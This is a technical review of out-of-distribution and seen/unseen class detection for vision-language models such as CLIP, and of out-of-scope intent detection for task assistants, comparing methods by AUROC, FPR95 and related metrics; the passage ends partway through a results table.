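In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that a model trained on internet-scale data has no unknown classes. They argue that such a model is still closed-set, whatever its training data, because it matches each image against a finite list of class names.

They tested six image-text classifiers of the time on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each image was run twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once without its true name, so every answer in the second run was wrong. A good detector would give high scores to the correct answers from the first run and low scores to all the answers from the second.

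None of the six models detected unfamiliar images well. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, even with each model's best confidence measure. CLIP's 46% means the threshold also accepted about 34,000 of the 50,000 forced errors, an FPR95 of about 69%. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct would have rejected at least 88% of the correct answers. The test is demanding because ImageNet has many similar classes, so if "husky" is missing from the list, "malamute" is still there. The test also has more images from unlisted classes than most deployed systems would encounter, which lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct.

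Miller and colleagues then added random strings such as "braxl" to the list and rejected any image whose best match was one of them. The table shows how adding 2,500 strings affected three of the models.

| Model | Accuracy with all names: before | After | Forced errors not rejected: before | After | Accepted answers that are correct: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 57.3% | 50,000 | 35,092 | 46.2% | 49.8% |
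| ImageBind | 76.8% | 68.4% | 50,000 | 22,872 | 52.8% | 66.1% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 69.1% | 50,000 | 21,230 | 54.7% | 68.2% |

The last two columns again use the threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers. For CLIP, the strings caught almost 15,000 errors but hardly improved the figure at this threshold. Miller and colleagues found that in some models the strings mostly removed errors that already had low confidence, which a threshold would have caught anyway.

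Adding real names to the list didn't solve the problem either. Miller and colleagues added WordNet classes related to ImageNet's, though not their closest relatives, and both accuracy and the detection of images of unlisted classes got worse as the list grew. They conclude that listing every noun may not be feasible.

NegLabel adds 10,000 words and improves detection, which seems to contradict this, but it chooses words as far from the list as possible. Miller and colleagues chose related words, which are more likely to be matched to pictures of listed classes. NegLabel also uses the extra words only to decide whether to reject a picture, so they can't become the picture's label, though they can still cause a picture of a listed class to be rejected.

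### Distant datasets and close relatives

Image-text detectors also do much better on distant classes than on classes similar to the listed ones. Li, Jiang and colleagues showed this by comparing three detectors, all with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the list. In the table, the distant sets are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection, and the similar sets are ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and NINCO.

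| Detector | Distant sets: AUROC | Distant sets: FPR95 | Similar sets: AUROC | Similar sets: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.807 | 68.9% | 0.599 | 81.0% |
| NegLabel | 0.943 | 25.7% | 0.755 | 74.7% |
| SynOOD | 0.962 | 17.1% | 0.776 | 71.7% |

SynOOD, from July 2025, is Li, Jiang and colleagues' own method. It creates pictures that look like those of a listed class but don't show it:

1. A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, names the background objects in a listed picture. For a panda, these might be bamboo, a tourist and a railing.
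2. An image generator repaints the picture with those objects in place of the panda, keeping the setting and style.
3. A detection score on the new picture guides further changes, so that the result ends up near the boundary between listed and unlisted.
4. The synthetic pictures, together with real ones, train a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder and adjust the vectors of about half of the negative labels.

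The best version of SynOOD used 50,000 synthetic pictures and 50,000 real ones, so the method isn't zero-shot. On the four datasets that Ming and colleagues used, it raised AUROC from NegLabel's 0.942 to 0.970 and cut FPR95 from 25.4% to 14.3%. Although SynOOD targets pictures near the boundary, it cut FPR95 by 8.6 points on the distant datasets in the table and by only 3.1 points on the similar ones, where it still accepts more than 70% of unlisted pictures.

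Detectors that use only images can do better on similar classes if they have enough training images. Li, Jiang and colleagues list four that trained on all of ImageNet, with AUROCs from 0.790 to 0.822 on similar sets. The best also reached 0.961 on distant sets, almost the same as SynOOD. These figures come from the benchmark's published results.

In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (September 2025), Lee, Cao and colleagues conclude that text gives a clear advantage. They tested a method that uses CLIP with listed names and negative prompts such as "an unrelated object". On Ming and colleagues' four datasets, it averaged an AUROC of 0.926 and an FPR95 of 32.9%, compared with 0.878 and 52.6% for the best image-only baseline in the study. But those baselines are all fairly simple. ReAct, a stronger image-only method in Li, Jiang and colleagues' table, got 0.930 and 31.4% on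 the same datasets, which weakens the conclusion. The main advantage of names may be that a detector can do about as well without training pictures.

Lee and colleagues' explanation of why the method works is better supported. They measured three properties of CLIP's shared space. Pictures of a listed class are usually closest to their own class's prompt, and they match their closest prompt more strongly, on average, than pictures of unlisted classes do. Comparing the listed prompts with negative ones separated the two groups further on all four datasets.

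### Asking a multimodal model for names

*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) presents MM-OOD, a detector that tries to supply the close relatives that NegLabel tends to leave out. It gives a multimodal language model the name and a typical picture of each listed class, and asks for other things that look similar. For a husky, the suggestions might include "gray wolf" and "red panda". The score is the highest softmax probability among the listed names, minus a quarter of the highest among the suggested ones.

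The test of the method used ten ImageNet classes and 20 related ones, such as dogs and wolves. Each group served once as the list of classes, while the other supplied the unlisted pictures. EOE, an earlier method, gets its suggestions from a language model using text alone.

| Extra names | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 0.985 | 7.4% |
| From text alone (EOE) | 0.987 | 6.7% |
| From text and pictures (MM-OOD) | 0.990 | 4.5% |
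| The true names of the unlisted classes | 0.999 | 0.2% |

With the true names (last row), CLIP makes almost no mistakes. The suggestions provide less than half of the improvement that the true names do. This test is much easier than the similar sets in Li, Jiang and colleagues' comparison, where the list had 1,000 names and MCM's FPR95 was 81%. MM-OOD uses pictures of the listed classes here, so it doesn't meet Miyai and colleagues' definition of zero-shot.

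For distant classes, Xu and colleagues found that showing the model pictures of the listed classes kept its suggested names too close to the list. For these classes, MM-OOD first asks for an outlier name using text alone, generates a picture of it, and shows the model that picture when asking for more names. Average FPR95 was 1.4% with lists of birds, cars, foods and pets, compared with 1.6% when scoring by the highest raw cosine without extra names. On the bird list, random WordNet words were nearly as good as the model's suggestions (4.3% against 3.9%).

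MM-OOD does badly when the list contains all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its best average FPR95 on the four distant datasets was 57.3%, slightly better than EOE's 58.3%. Xu and colleagues report no other results for that list. In 2022, Ming and colleagues got 42.7% with MCM, using the same size of CLIP model and no extra names.

The operator also has to decide in advance whether to expect similar or distant classes. If the operator doesn't know, Xu and colleagues suggest using half of the names from each procedure.

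### Sensitivity to wording

Lee and colleagues found that changing the text affected detection more than degrading the pictures. Blur and most kinds of noise had little effect on AUROC, though heavy salt-and-pepper noise lowered it more. Rewording the prompts for the listed classes often lowered AUROC too, and it tended to fall further when the new prompts were farther from the originals in CLIP's text space. The correlation was moderate, about −0.42, so distance alone doesn't predict how well a new wording will work. Lee and colleagues also call the method vulnerable to text attacks, but their evidence comes from varying the length and vocabulary of the negative prompts, not from actual attacks.

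Using several wordings can help. Ming and colleagues used a larger version of CLIP and averaged the text vectors of five sentence templates, including "A blurry photo of a cow". This lowered FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.2% to 35.2%.

Broad category names make poor negative labels. Lee and colleagues added "a photo of a pet" to the negative prompts for a list of pet breeds, and detection became much worse. A picture of a listed breed also matches "pet", so the new prompt lowered the scores of pictures the detector should accept. The same happened with lists of foods, birds and dogs.

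Detection also depends on the choice of image-text model. With the same method, Google's ALIGN had an FPR95 of 4.6% on nature photographs and 60.7% on textures, while a small version of CLIP had 24.1% and 39.2%. An operator who tested only on nature photographs would choose ALIGN and then miss more than half of the unfamiliar textures.

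## What happens to seen/unseen detection when an image-text model is tuned?

CLIP can sort pictures among any list of names without further training, but tuning it on a few labelled pictures can usually improve its accuracy. If those pictures cover only some of the names, tuning recreates the GZSL problem. The names with pictures become seen classes and the others unseen classes, and the tuned model may do worse on the unseen classes than it did before.

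### Prompt tuning and the base-to-new test

Prompt tuning leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. CoOp, the best-known method, replaces the words "a photo of a" in front of each class name with a short series of learned vectors. Training adjusts the vectors to match labelled pictures with the right names. CoCoOp, a 2022 follow-up, was designed to address CoOp's poor accuracy on unseen classes. It adds a small network that computes an extra vector from each picture, so the prompt varies with the picture.

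The usual test of these methods, called base-to-new, splits a dataset's classes in half. The method tunes the model on a few pictures, often 16, of each seen ("base") class. The tuned model then chooses among the seen names for pictures of seen classes, and among the unseen ("new") names for pictures of unseen classes. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies.

Researchers call this score H, but it differs from the H of GZSL, where each picture is compared with every class name, seen and unseen. The base-to-new test compares each picture only with names from the correct group, which is equivalent to using a perfect seen/unseen gate. Suppose a picture of a horse, an unseen class, has a cosine of 0.27 with "zebra", a seen class, and 0.25 with "horse". The test counts the picture as correct because "zebra" isn't on the list of unseen names, but in use, with both lists combined,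 the model would answer "zebra".

*DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy with all the base and new class names as candidates. Tuning sometimes moved this accuracy and H in opposite directions. With one version of CLIP, a tuning method called SHIP raised average base-to-new H over 11 datasets from 67.1 to 69.3 but lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 59.9%. On a dataset of aircraft models, CoOp lowered H from 30.3 to 29.4 but raised accuracy from 23.9% to 24.8%.

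### Routing between tuned and untuned classifiers

Zhou and colleagues address this by using the tuned model for pictures that a gate labels as seen and untuned CLIP for the rest. Their simplest gate, which is calibrated stacking with γ set to zero, compares untuned CLIP's highest probability for a seen name with its highest for an unseen one.

Their argument for the design uses the log loss, −log p(y), which splits into two parts:

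−log p(y) = −log p(group) − log p(y | group)

The gate labels each picture "seen" or "unseen". If its average loss is at most ε and the classifier's is at most δ, the total loss for untuned CLIP is at most ε + δ. If tuning lowers the classifier's limit by Δ on seen classes, and a share α of the pictures come from those classes, the limit on the total falls to ε + δ − αΔ. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.8, Δ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, it falls from 1.30 to 1.15. These are upper limits, so the actual loss may not fall. The gate's contribution to the limit, ε, doesn't change.

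In practice the simple gate worked well. The figures are average accuracies over the 11 datasets, with all names competing.

| System | Unseen classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 65.5% | 63.9% |
| CoOp | 57.7% | 65.6% |
| Both, with the simple gate | 68.2% | 68.0% |

CoOp alone lost almost eight points on unseen classes. The combination did better than untuned CLIP on those classes, perhaps because the tuned classifier can still choose any name and so corrects some of the gate's mistakes.

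The full method, DeCoOp, trains its gate. Like COSMO, it makes some seen classes stand in for unseen ones:

1. Divide the seen classes into simulated seen and simulated unseen classes in three different ways, so that every class plays the unseen part at least once.
2. For each division, tune a prompt that serves as a detector.
3. Use the simulated classes to find a threshold for each detector, and average the three thresholds.
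4. Tune a classifier to go with each detector. It learns the labels of the training pictures that its detector accepts, and keeps its predictions close to untuned CLIP's on those that the detector rejects.
5. At test time, take the highest of the three detectors' scores. If it is below the threshold, use untuned CLIP. Otherwise use the classifier that belongs to the highest-scoring detector.

The detector's loss is

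L = classification loss + max{0, 0.4 + Ent_seen − Ent_unseen}

where the last two terms are the average entropies of its predictions on the simulated seen and unseen classes. If these are 0.3 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.2. It disappears once the unseen average is at least 0.4 higher. Mandal and colleagues' detector for videos had a similar aim but learned from synthetic examples, while DeCoOp uses real pictures of held-out classes.

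DeCoOp takes the highest of three detectors' scores because a single detector would treat its own held-out classes as unfamiliar. The drawback is that a picture of a truly unseen class has three chances to be accepted as seen.

| Method | Base-to-new H | Accuracy, all names | AUROC, seen against unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 70.8 | 63.9% | 0.807 |
| SHIP | 72.3 | 64.5% | 0.807 |
| CoCoOp | 74.7 | 67.7% | 0.787 |
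| DeCoOp | 76.1 | 69.7% | 0.916 |

DeCoOp had the highest accuracy on 10 of the 11 datasets. Part of its lead over untuned CLIP comes from averaging several prompts in DeCoOp's untuned classifier, which alone raises CLIP's accuracy to 65.4%. The AUROC ranges from 0.755 on textures to 0.975 or higher on ImageNet and some other sets of objects and animals.

Zhou and colleagues note that the system knows the names of the unseen classes at test time, which it wouldn't in ordinary OOD detection. If an image shows a platypus and "platypus" is among neither the seen nor the unseen classes, either classifier will still give it one of the listed names.

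### One score for the gate and both classifiers

Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenworldAUC*, object to accuracy over all names because it depends on the ratio of seen to unseen test pictures. When they tested TCP, another prompt-tuning method, on textures, accuracy was 67.7% with ten seen pictures for every unseen one and 40.9% with ten unseen pictures for every seen one.

Averaging AUROC with the two classifiers' accuracies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system is given two pictures of seen classes. If the gate and the classifier are both wrong about the first and both right about the second, the system names one picture correctly. If the gate is wrong only about the first and the classifier is wrong only about the second, the system names neither. In both cases, the gate and the classifier are each right half the time, so the average is the same.

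OpenworldAUC avoids this by scoring pairs. It takes one random picture from a seen class and one from an unseen class, and gives the probability that all three of these hold:

- the seen expert names the seen picture correctly;
- the unseen expert names the unseen picture correctly;
- the gate gives the unseen picture the higher novelty score.

In the earlier example with six photographs, the gate ranked seven of the nine pairs correctly. If the unseen expert mistakes the dolphin for a seal, the dolphin's two correctly ranked pairs no longer count, which leaves five of nine, or 0.56. AUSUC gave the same figure because it measures the same area as Hua and colleagues' metric, apart from whether one averages over pictures or over classes. Hua and colleagues present their metric as new, but Chao and colleagues introduced AUSUC in 2016.

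They also propose a method, GMoP, that trains for this score. One learned prompt classifies the seen classes, three others act as detectors, and a fixed, handwritten prompt classifies the unseen classes, since a prompt tuned on seen classes would overfit to them. The detectors learn from simulated unseen classes, as in DeCoOp. If r is a detector's familiarity score, the loss for a pair is

w_seen × w_unseen × (1 − (r_seen − r_unseen))²

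Scores of 0.8 for the seen picture and 0.3 for the unseen one give 0.25 before weighting, and swapping the scores gives 2.25. The weights are larger when the classifiers give the correct names high scores, because ranking a pair correctly doesn't help if the system then misnames one of the pictures. Removing the weights lowers average OpenworldAUC only slightly, from 0.609 to 0.603.

Hua and colleagues reran ten other systems on the same 11 datasets. The table shows GMoP and seven of those systems. DePT-Kg is a separate method meant to keep knowledge of seen classes apart from more general knowledge.

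| Method | Base-to-new H | AUROC | OpenworldAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 71.6 | 0.796 | 0.478 |
| CoOp | 70.7 | 0.843 | 0.476 |
| LoCoOp | 71.4 | 0.899 | 0.526 |
| PromptSRC | 78.8 | 0.862 | 0.582 |
| DeCoOp | 76.1 | 0.907 | 0.588 |
| TCP | 78.6 | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| DePT-Kg | 78.4 | 0.874 | 0.590 |
| GMoP | 78.2 | 0.911 | 0.609 |

PromptSRC ranked first of the 11 methods on base-to-new H but fifth on OpenworldAUC, while DeCoOp rose from eighth to fourth. LoCoOp, which is designed for OOD detection, ranked third on AUROC but only ninth on OpenworldAUC because its classification is weak. The order in the middle is not very reliable, since less than 0.01 separates second place from fifth.

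GMoP's lead also shrinks when the unseen classes are less closely related to the seen ones. With 500 ImageNet classes as seen and seven other datasets as unseen, GMoP scored 0.437 and DeCoOp scored 0.432.

In these reruns, tuning didn't always harm detection. Zhou and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both found that CoOp was worse than untuned CLIP at separating seen car models from unseen ones, but CoOp's AUROC was higher than CLIP's on eight of the 11 datasets, and on average. CoOp's OpenworldAUC was still slightly lower than CLIP's, so its better ranking didn't make up for its naming mistakes.

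A change in image style hurt GMoP's classification more than its seen/unseen gate. From ImageNet photographs to sketches of the same classes, the gate's AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.917, while base-to-new H for classification fell from 73.2 to 51.6.

OpenworldAUC varied only between 0.354 and 0.386 in the test with different mixes of texture pictures, so it is suitable for comparing methods when the mix is unknown. But an operator who expects 1% of pictures to come from unseen classes needs the accuracy for that mix at a particular threshold, which OpenworldAUC doesn't provide.

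### Confidence in names without training pictures

A tuned model can rank pictures well and still assign the wrong probabilities. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) addresses this problem for unseen classes with distance-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature for each picture by how far the predicted name is from the names of the seen classes in CLIP's text space, instead of using one temperature for every picture. The method improved calibration on unseen classes after prompt tuning and preserved it on seen classes.

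Suppose a tuned model assigns a horse photograph a probability of 0.90 for "horse" and 0.10 for "zebra", and is usually overconfident about class names as far from the seen classes as "horse" is. A temperature of 2 would lower the 0.90 to 0.75, and "horse" would still be the top prediction.

The correction relies on the predicted name, so it can miss the mistakes that matter most to a gate. If the model gives the same horse 0.90 for "zebra", a seen class, the method applies the temperature for "zebra" and may leave the 0.90 unchanged. A gate that uses these confidences would still need the earlier correction for the share of unseen inputs.

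### When tuned detectors meet new classes and styles

DeCoOp and GMoP separate seen classes from unseen ones, but a detector for unlisted classes has to accept both kinds if they are on the list. For example, if an operator tunes the detector on ImageNet and then gives it a list of birds, it should accept pictures of those birds, even though it never trained on any, and reject everything else.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that tuned detectors often do this badly (*Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). The researchers tuned detectors on ImageNet and tested them with three kinds of list: ImageNet's own classes, classes from other datasets, and ImageNet classes in new styles such as sketches. The table gives FPR95, the share of unlisted pictures that a detector accepts. It includes MCM and NegLabel, the untuned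 detectors from the previous section, for comparison.

| Detector | ImageNet | Classes from other datasets | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (untuned) | 43.9% | 45.8% | 70.8% |
| LoCoOp | 37.0% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| SCT | 26.5% | 48.9% | 50.4% |
| NegLabel (untuned) | 25.4% | 35.8% | 30.3% |
| LAPT | 23.4% | 40.4% | 44.9% |
| KR-NFT | 22.8% | 35.0% | 28.1% |

LoCoOp did better than MCM on ImageNet but worse on the other datasets and on new styles. LAPT showed the same pattern against NegLabel. Tuning didn't always hurt, since SCT beat MCM by 20 points on new styles. But all five tuned rival methods in the study did worse than untuned NegLabel on both the other datasets and the new styles.

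KR-NFT, Zhu and colleagues' own method, is a tuned version of NegLabel. It leaves the prompts alone and adjusts the text vectors that come out of the encoder:

c′ = normalise(α ⊙ c + β)

Here c is the original vector for a name, α scales each of its elements, and β shifts them. Listed names share one pair of α and β, and the 10,000 negative labels share another. A small network also adjusts both pairs for each picture.

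Training uses four images per ImageNet class. The method takes 256 random crops of each image. The 32 crops that best match the class name serve as examples of the class, and the 32 that match it least, which are mostly background, serve as examples to reject. Another loss term, the average of 1 − cos(c, c′), penalises changes to the text vectors.

That penalty was essential. Adjusting the text vectors without it or the per-picture network lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by only 0.4 points, but raised it from 12.2% to 26.1% on CIFAR-10. The network brought the CIFAR-10 figure down to 20.4%, and the penalty brought it down to 11.9%. However, the penalty raises the full method's FPR95 on ImageNet from 19.1% to 22.8%, so an operator whose list never changes would do better to leave it out.

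The paper's headline gains for KR-NFT, 5.4 points on other datasets and 16.8 on new styles, are over LAPT. Over NegLabel, which needs no tuning, the gains are 0.8 and 2.1 points, so KR-NFT mostly avoids the harm that other tuning does. The test of new classes is easier than it sounds, because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs, and ImageNet has several kinds of cat and many breeds of dog. On unlisted classes that resemble ImageNet's own, FPR95 fell only from 68.2% to 67.2%.

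### ΔEnergy

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, try to improve both the detection of unlisted classes and the naming of familiar classes in new styles. Their score, ΔEnergy, measures how much a picture's overall match with the list depends on its best-matching name. In the simplest version, with s_j for the cosine with name j and τ for a temperature, the calculation is:

1. Compute log Σ exp(s_j/τ) over all the listed names.
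2. Set the highest cosine to zero and compute it again.
3. Subtract the second result from the first. A large drop suggests a listed class.

By one of their theorems, a familiar picture with a higher best cosine than an unfamiliar one also has a higher ΔEnergy. The other cosines can break this rule, as two photographs from the MCM example show when the list is cow, horse and zebra and τ is 0.05.

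| Photograph | Cosines: cow, horse, zebra | MCM | ΔEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden cow (listed) | 0.22, 0.19, 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Platypus (unlisted) | 0.20, 0.14, 0.12 | 0.67 | 1.06 |

The cow photograph's highest cosine is larger than the other photograph's, but the cow also resembles a horse, so removing "cow" makes less difference. ΔEnergy therefore ranks the two photographs in the wrong order, as MCM does. The theorem needs a further condition on the remaining cosines.

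Another theorem states that ΔEnergy accepts no more unfamiliar pictures than MCM does at the same threshold if the best cosine is at most τ ln 2. At τ = 1 this limit is 0.69, and CLIP's cosines easily stay below it, but at τ = 0.05 it is 0.035, and they rarely would. Under this condition ΔEnergy is no higher than the MCM score for any picture, so at the same threshold it also accepts no more familiar pictures. A fair comparison would set each detector's threshold separately, for example so that each accepts 95% of familiar pictures.

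The tuning method that goes with the score keeps only the elements of each training picture's vector that contribute most to the best match and masks the rest. It adjusts the prompt so that the masked vector still matches the list well. Zhu, Yang and colleagues prove that this raises a lower limit on ΔEnergy for familiar classes if masking changes the predictions enough. They also prove that the classification loss then curves similarly for masked and unmasked pictures, a property other researchers have linked to robustness under appearance shift. The second proof assumes that masking moves each picture's vector only slightly and that the losses are smooth near the solution.

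The paper reports that its approach beats recent methods by 10% to 25% in AUROC on difficult benchmarks. These results are stronger support than the theorems, because the main theorem's condition doesn't guarantee the ranking.

### A model tuned on one environment after another

Some systems are tuned several times, for example on farm animals and later on sea animals. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, use the term "environment" for each set of pictures and names, and ask when a detector for one environment can reject pictures from another. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

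The detector accepts a picture if its highest cosine with the current names is at least ℓ. Let m be the average highest cosine for pictures from the current environment, and q the average for pictures from another environment. The gap is γ = m − q. If the gap is positive, the detector is guaranteed an AUROC of at least

γ² / (γ² + ν)

where ν is the sum of the two groups' variances. With averages of 0.30 and 0.20 and standard deviations of 0.03, the guarantee is 0.85. If the cosines followed bell curves, the real AUROC would be 0.99. The guarantee is lower because it has to hold for distributions of any shape.

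Sekeh and Wisell call an environment hard when the gap is no larger than some small margin η, and conclude that no threshold which keeps the familiar pictures can reliably reject the others. Their theorem is weaker than that. For thresholds below m − η, it guarantees that the detector accepts at least these shares:

- familiar pictures: (m − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)
- pictures from the hard environment: (m − η − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)

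With m = 0.30, η = 0.02 and ℓ = 0.20, the shares are 12.5% and 10%. These are minimums, and the real acceptance rates could be much further apart. Suppose the two averages are 0.30 and 0.28 and the cosines follow bell curves with standard deviations of 0.005. A threshold of 0.29 would then accept 97.7% of familiar pictures and 2.3% of the others. The theorem doesn't rule this out because 0.29 is above m − η. Whether a small gap between the averages is a problem depends on how widely the cosines vary.

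A negative gap is more serious. It could occur if the listed animals are half-hidden and the unlisted ones are clear photographs of close relatives. When the gap is negative, AUROC can't exceed ν / (ν + γ²). With a gap of −0.05 and standard deviations of 0.03, the limit is 0.42, which is worse than guessing. If the gap is only slightly negative, the limit is close to 1 and barely constrains AUROC.

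Similar pictures make a small gap more likely. Let δ be 1 minus the average cosine between familiar pictures and their correct names, and σ be 1 minus the average cosine between paired pictures from the two environments. Then

q ≥ 1 − (√δ + √σ)²

With δ = 0.7, typical of untuned CLIP, and σ = 0.2, the lower limit on q is −0.65, which barely constrains q. If tuning lowered δ to 0.1 and the environments were closer, with σ = 0.05, the limit would be 0.71. Pictures from the other environment would then have to match the current names fairly well too.

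Pooling the names from all environments causes a further problem, which Sekeh and Wisell call cascaded failure. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the current list contains only sea animals. A picture of a cow best matches "seal", with a cosine of 0.22, so the detector rejects it. If the pool still contains "cow", with a cosine of 0.30, the detector accepts the picture. Adding names can raise a picture's highest cosine but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold the detector accepts at least as many pictures from past environments as it would with the current list alone.

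The guaranteed minimum is also higher for environments the model learned well. If pictures from a past environment match their own names at 0.30 on average and the threshold is 0.25, the detector accepts at least 6.7% of them. With an average of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.70, the minimum is 33%.

This is a failure only if past environments count as unfamiliar. That makes sense for a detector that has to flag when a camera has moved from the sea to a farm, but in a system meant to recognise every animal it has learned, accepting the cow is correct. The proof that acceptance never falls also holds only if the image encoder and the stored text vectors stay the same, and further tuning may change them.

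As an alternative to pooling, Sekeh and Wisell propose computing a weighted match with the previous environment's names, then adding it to the MCM score if the two environments are similar and subtracting it if they aren't. They prove that, for similar environments, the new score accepts no more unfamiliar pictures than MCM does at an adjusted threshold. The proof assumes that the sum of exponentials in the softmax is at least as large for the old names as for the new ones, and that every unfamiliar picture's best matches stay within certain limits. They didn't check either assumption on data. The theorem also doesn't compare how many familiar pictures the two detectors accept, so it doesn't show which is better.

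## Can a gate detect unfamiliar requests to language models?

A gate needs a list of classes. Assistants that set alarms or move money have such a list because their developers decide in advance which tasks the software can do. General-purpose language models will attempt almost any request, so it is much less clear which requests would count as unfamiliar.

### Intents and requests that fit none of them

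Task assistants sort each request into an intent, the action that the user wants. Suppose a banking assistant has labelled examples of "transfer money" and "check balance", and its developers then add "freeze card" with only a description. The first two intents are seen, and the third is unseen. A request for a joke is out of scope because it belongs to an unlisted class.

*Learning Class-Transductive Intent Representations for Zero-shot Intent Detection* (2020) points out that a system can handle both seen and unseen intents by first detecting requests that match no seen intent, then choosing an unseen intent for each of them. This method is a hard gate with two experts.

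*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) tested how well classifiers recognise requests they can't handle. Its dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten areas such as banking and travel, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so the style is similar. In one out-of-scope request, the user asks how their sports teams are doing, and in another, they ask the assistant to create a contact for "mom". When the researchers asked for out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of those they received fell outside all 150 intents.

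The table shows several ways of detecting them with BERT, a language model from 2018 that the researchers tuned on the dataset.

| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "out of scope" class, 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold on the classifier's confidence | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate gate, 250 out-of-scope and 1,000 in-scope examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |
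| Separate gate, with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added as out-of-scope examples | 96.0% | 40.4% |

BERT identified the intents almost perfectly but missed between 41% and 60% of the out-of-scope requests. The best system, a commercial-style toolkit named Rasa, caught 66% when given 250 out-of-scope examples. With the same 250 examples, a separate gate did worse than an extra out-of-scope class. The Wikipedia sentences didn't help, perhaps because they were so unlike requests to an assistant.

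The way Larson and colleagues chose the threshold may have hurt its performance. They took the value with the best validation score over all classes, but only 100 of the 3,100 validation requests (about 3%) were out of scope, compared with 18% of the test requests. A threshold that suits 3% will let too many out-of-scope requests through at 18%, which is the reverse of the base-rate problem with image gates.

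Later methods rank these requests much better. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reran a 2021 method that uses the intent labels and measured an AUROC of 0.982 on CLINC150. The dataset is still in use, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

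### A Gaussian gate for new intents

Fan, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Unknown Intent Detection Using Gaussian Mixture Model*, put a gate in front of ReCapsNet, an existing zero-shot system that builds a classifier for each unseen intent out of those for similar seen intents. The gate, SEG, resembles the density gates for images:

1. A network turns each request into a short vector, with only four numbers in one of the tests.
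2. The same network encodes the name or description of each seen intent. The result is the centre of that intent's Gaussian.
3. Training moves requests towards the centre of their own intent.
4. For a new request, the gate computes the local outlier factor, a relative of the outlier probability that Socher and colleagues used in 2013.
5. If the factor shows that the request is much more isolated than its neighbours, ReCapsNet chooses among the unseen intents. Otherwise it chooses among the seen ones.

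If all intents are equally common and equally spread out, the training loss for a request of intent y is

−log( exp(−d_y) / Σ_k exp(−d_k) ) + λd_y

where d_k is half the squared distance from the request to centre k, scaled by the Gaussian's spread, and λ is 0.5. With two intents and distances of 1 and 3, the first term is only 0.13, because the request is already clearly nearer to the right centre. The second term adds 0.5, so training keeps pulling the request inwards. The full formula also multiplies d_y in the numerator by a margin m, meant to push the intents further apart, but Fan and colleagues set m to 1, which has no effect.

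The table gives accuracies for the best version, in which the gate also receives some of ReCapsNet's features. SNIPS is a set of English requests with seven intents, and SMP-2018 is a Chinese set with 30.

| Dataset | System | Seen intents | Unseen intents | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | ReCapsNet alone | 95.1% | 9.9% | 47.1% |
| SNIPS | With the gate | 86.4% | 69.6% | 76.9% |
| SMP-2018 | ReCapsNet alone | 81.1% | 19.6% | 56.9% |
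| SMP-2018 | With the gate | 68.2% | 48.5% | 60.5% |

On SNIPS, the gate lowers accuracy by 8.7 points on seen intents and raises it by 59.7 points on unseen ones, so it improves overall accuracy when more than about 13% of requests have unseen intents. On SMP-2018, that share must exceed about 31%. Both test sets were above these thresholds, with unseen intents making up roughly 57% of requests in SNIPS and 39% in SMP-2018.

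Using the intents' descriptions as centres mattered a lot. Without them, accuracy on unseen SNIPS intents was 46.4%, though accuracy on seen ones was higher, at 92.2%. The descriptions cover only seen intents, and the gate itself uses no information about unseen ones.

In *Generalized Zero-shot Intent Detection via Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), Siddique, Jamour and colleagues retested Fan and colleagues' system on two harder datasets, SGD and MultiWOZ. Its accuracy on unseen intents fell to about 37% on both. They attribute the drop to the outlier detector, which fails when intents have similar meanings, such as "FindRestaurant" and "FindHotel".

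Their own system, RIDE, matches requests with intents through a graph of everyday knowledge. For "I am feeling hungry", the graph links hunger to eating and eating to restaurants, which supports "FindRestaurant". For each of the graph's 35 relations, RIDE scores the request's link to the intent's verb and its link to the intent's noun, each in both directions. This gives 140 scores, which RIDE can compute for both seen and unseen intents.

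RIDE's optional gate is trained on requests labelled as seen and on an unlabelled mixture of seen and unseen requests. A classifier is trained to separate the labelled requests from the mixture. Its output can then be corrected for the share of seen requests that have labels, which gives an estimate of the probability that a request is seen.

| Dataset | Gate's accuracy | Unseen intents: without gate | Unseen intents: with gate | Seen intents: without gate | Seen intents: with gate |
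|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 93.7% | 87.3% | 90.5% | 89.1% | 91.8% |
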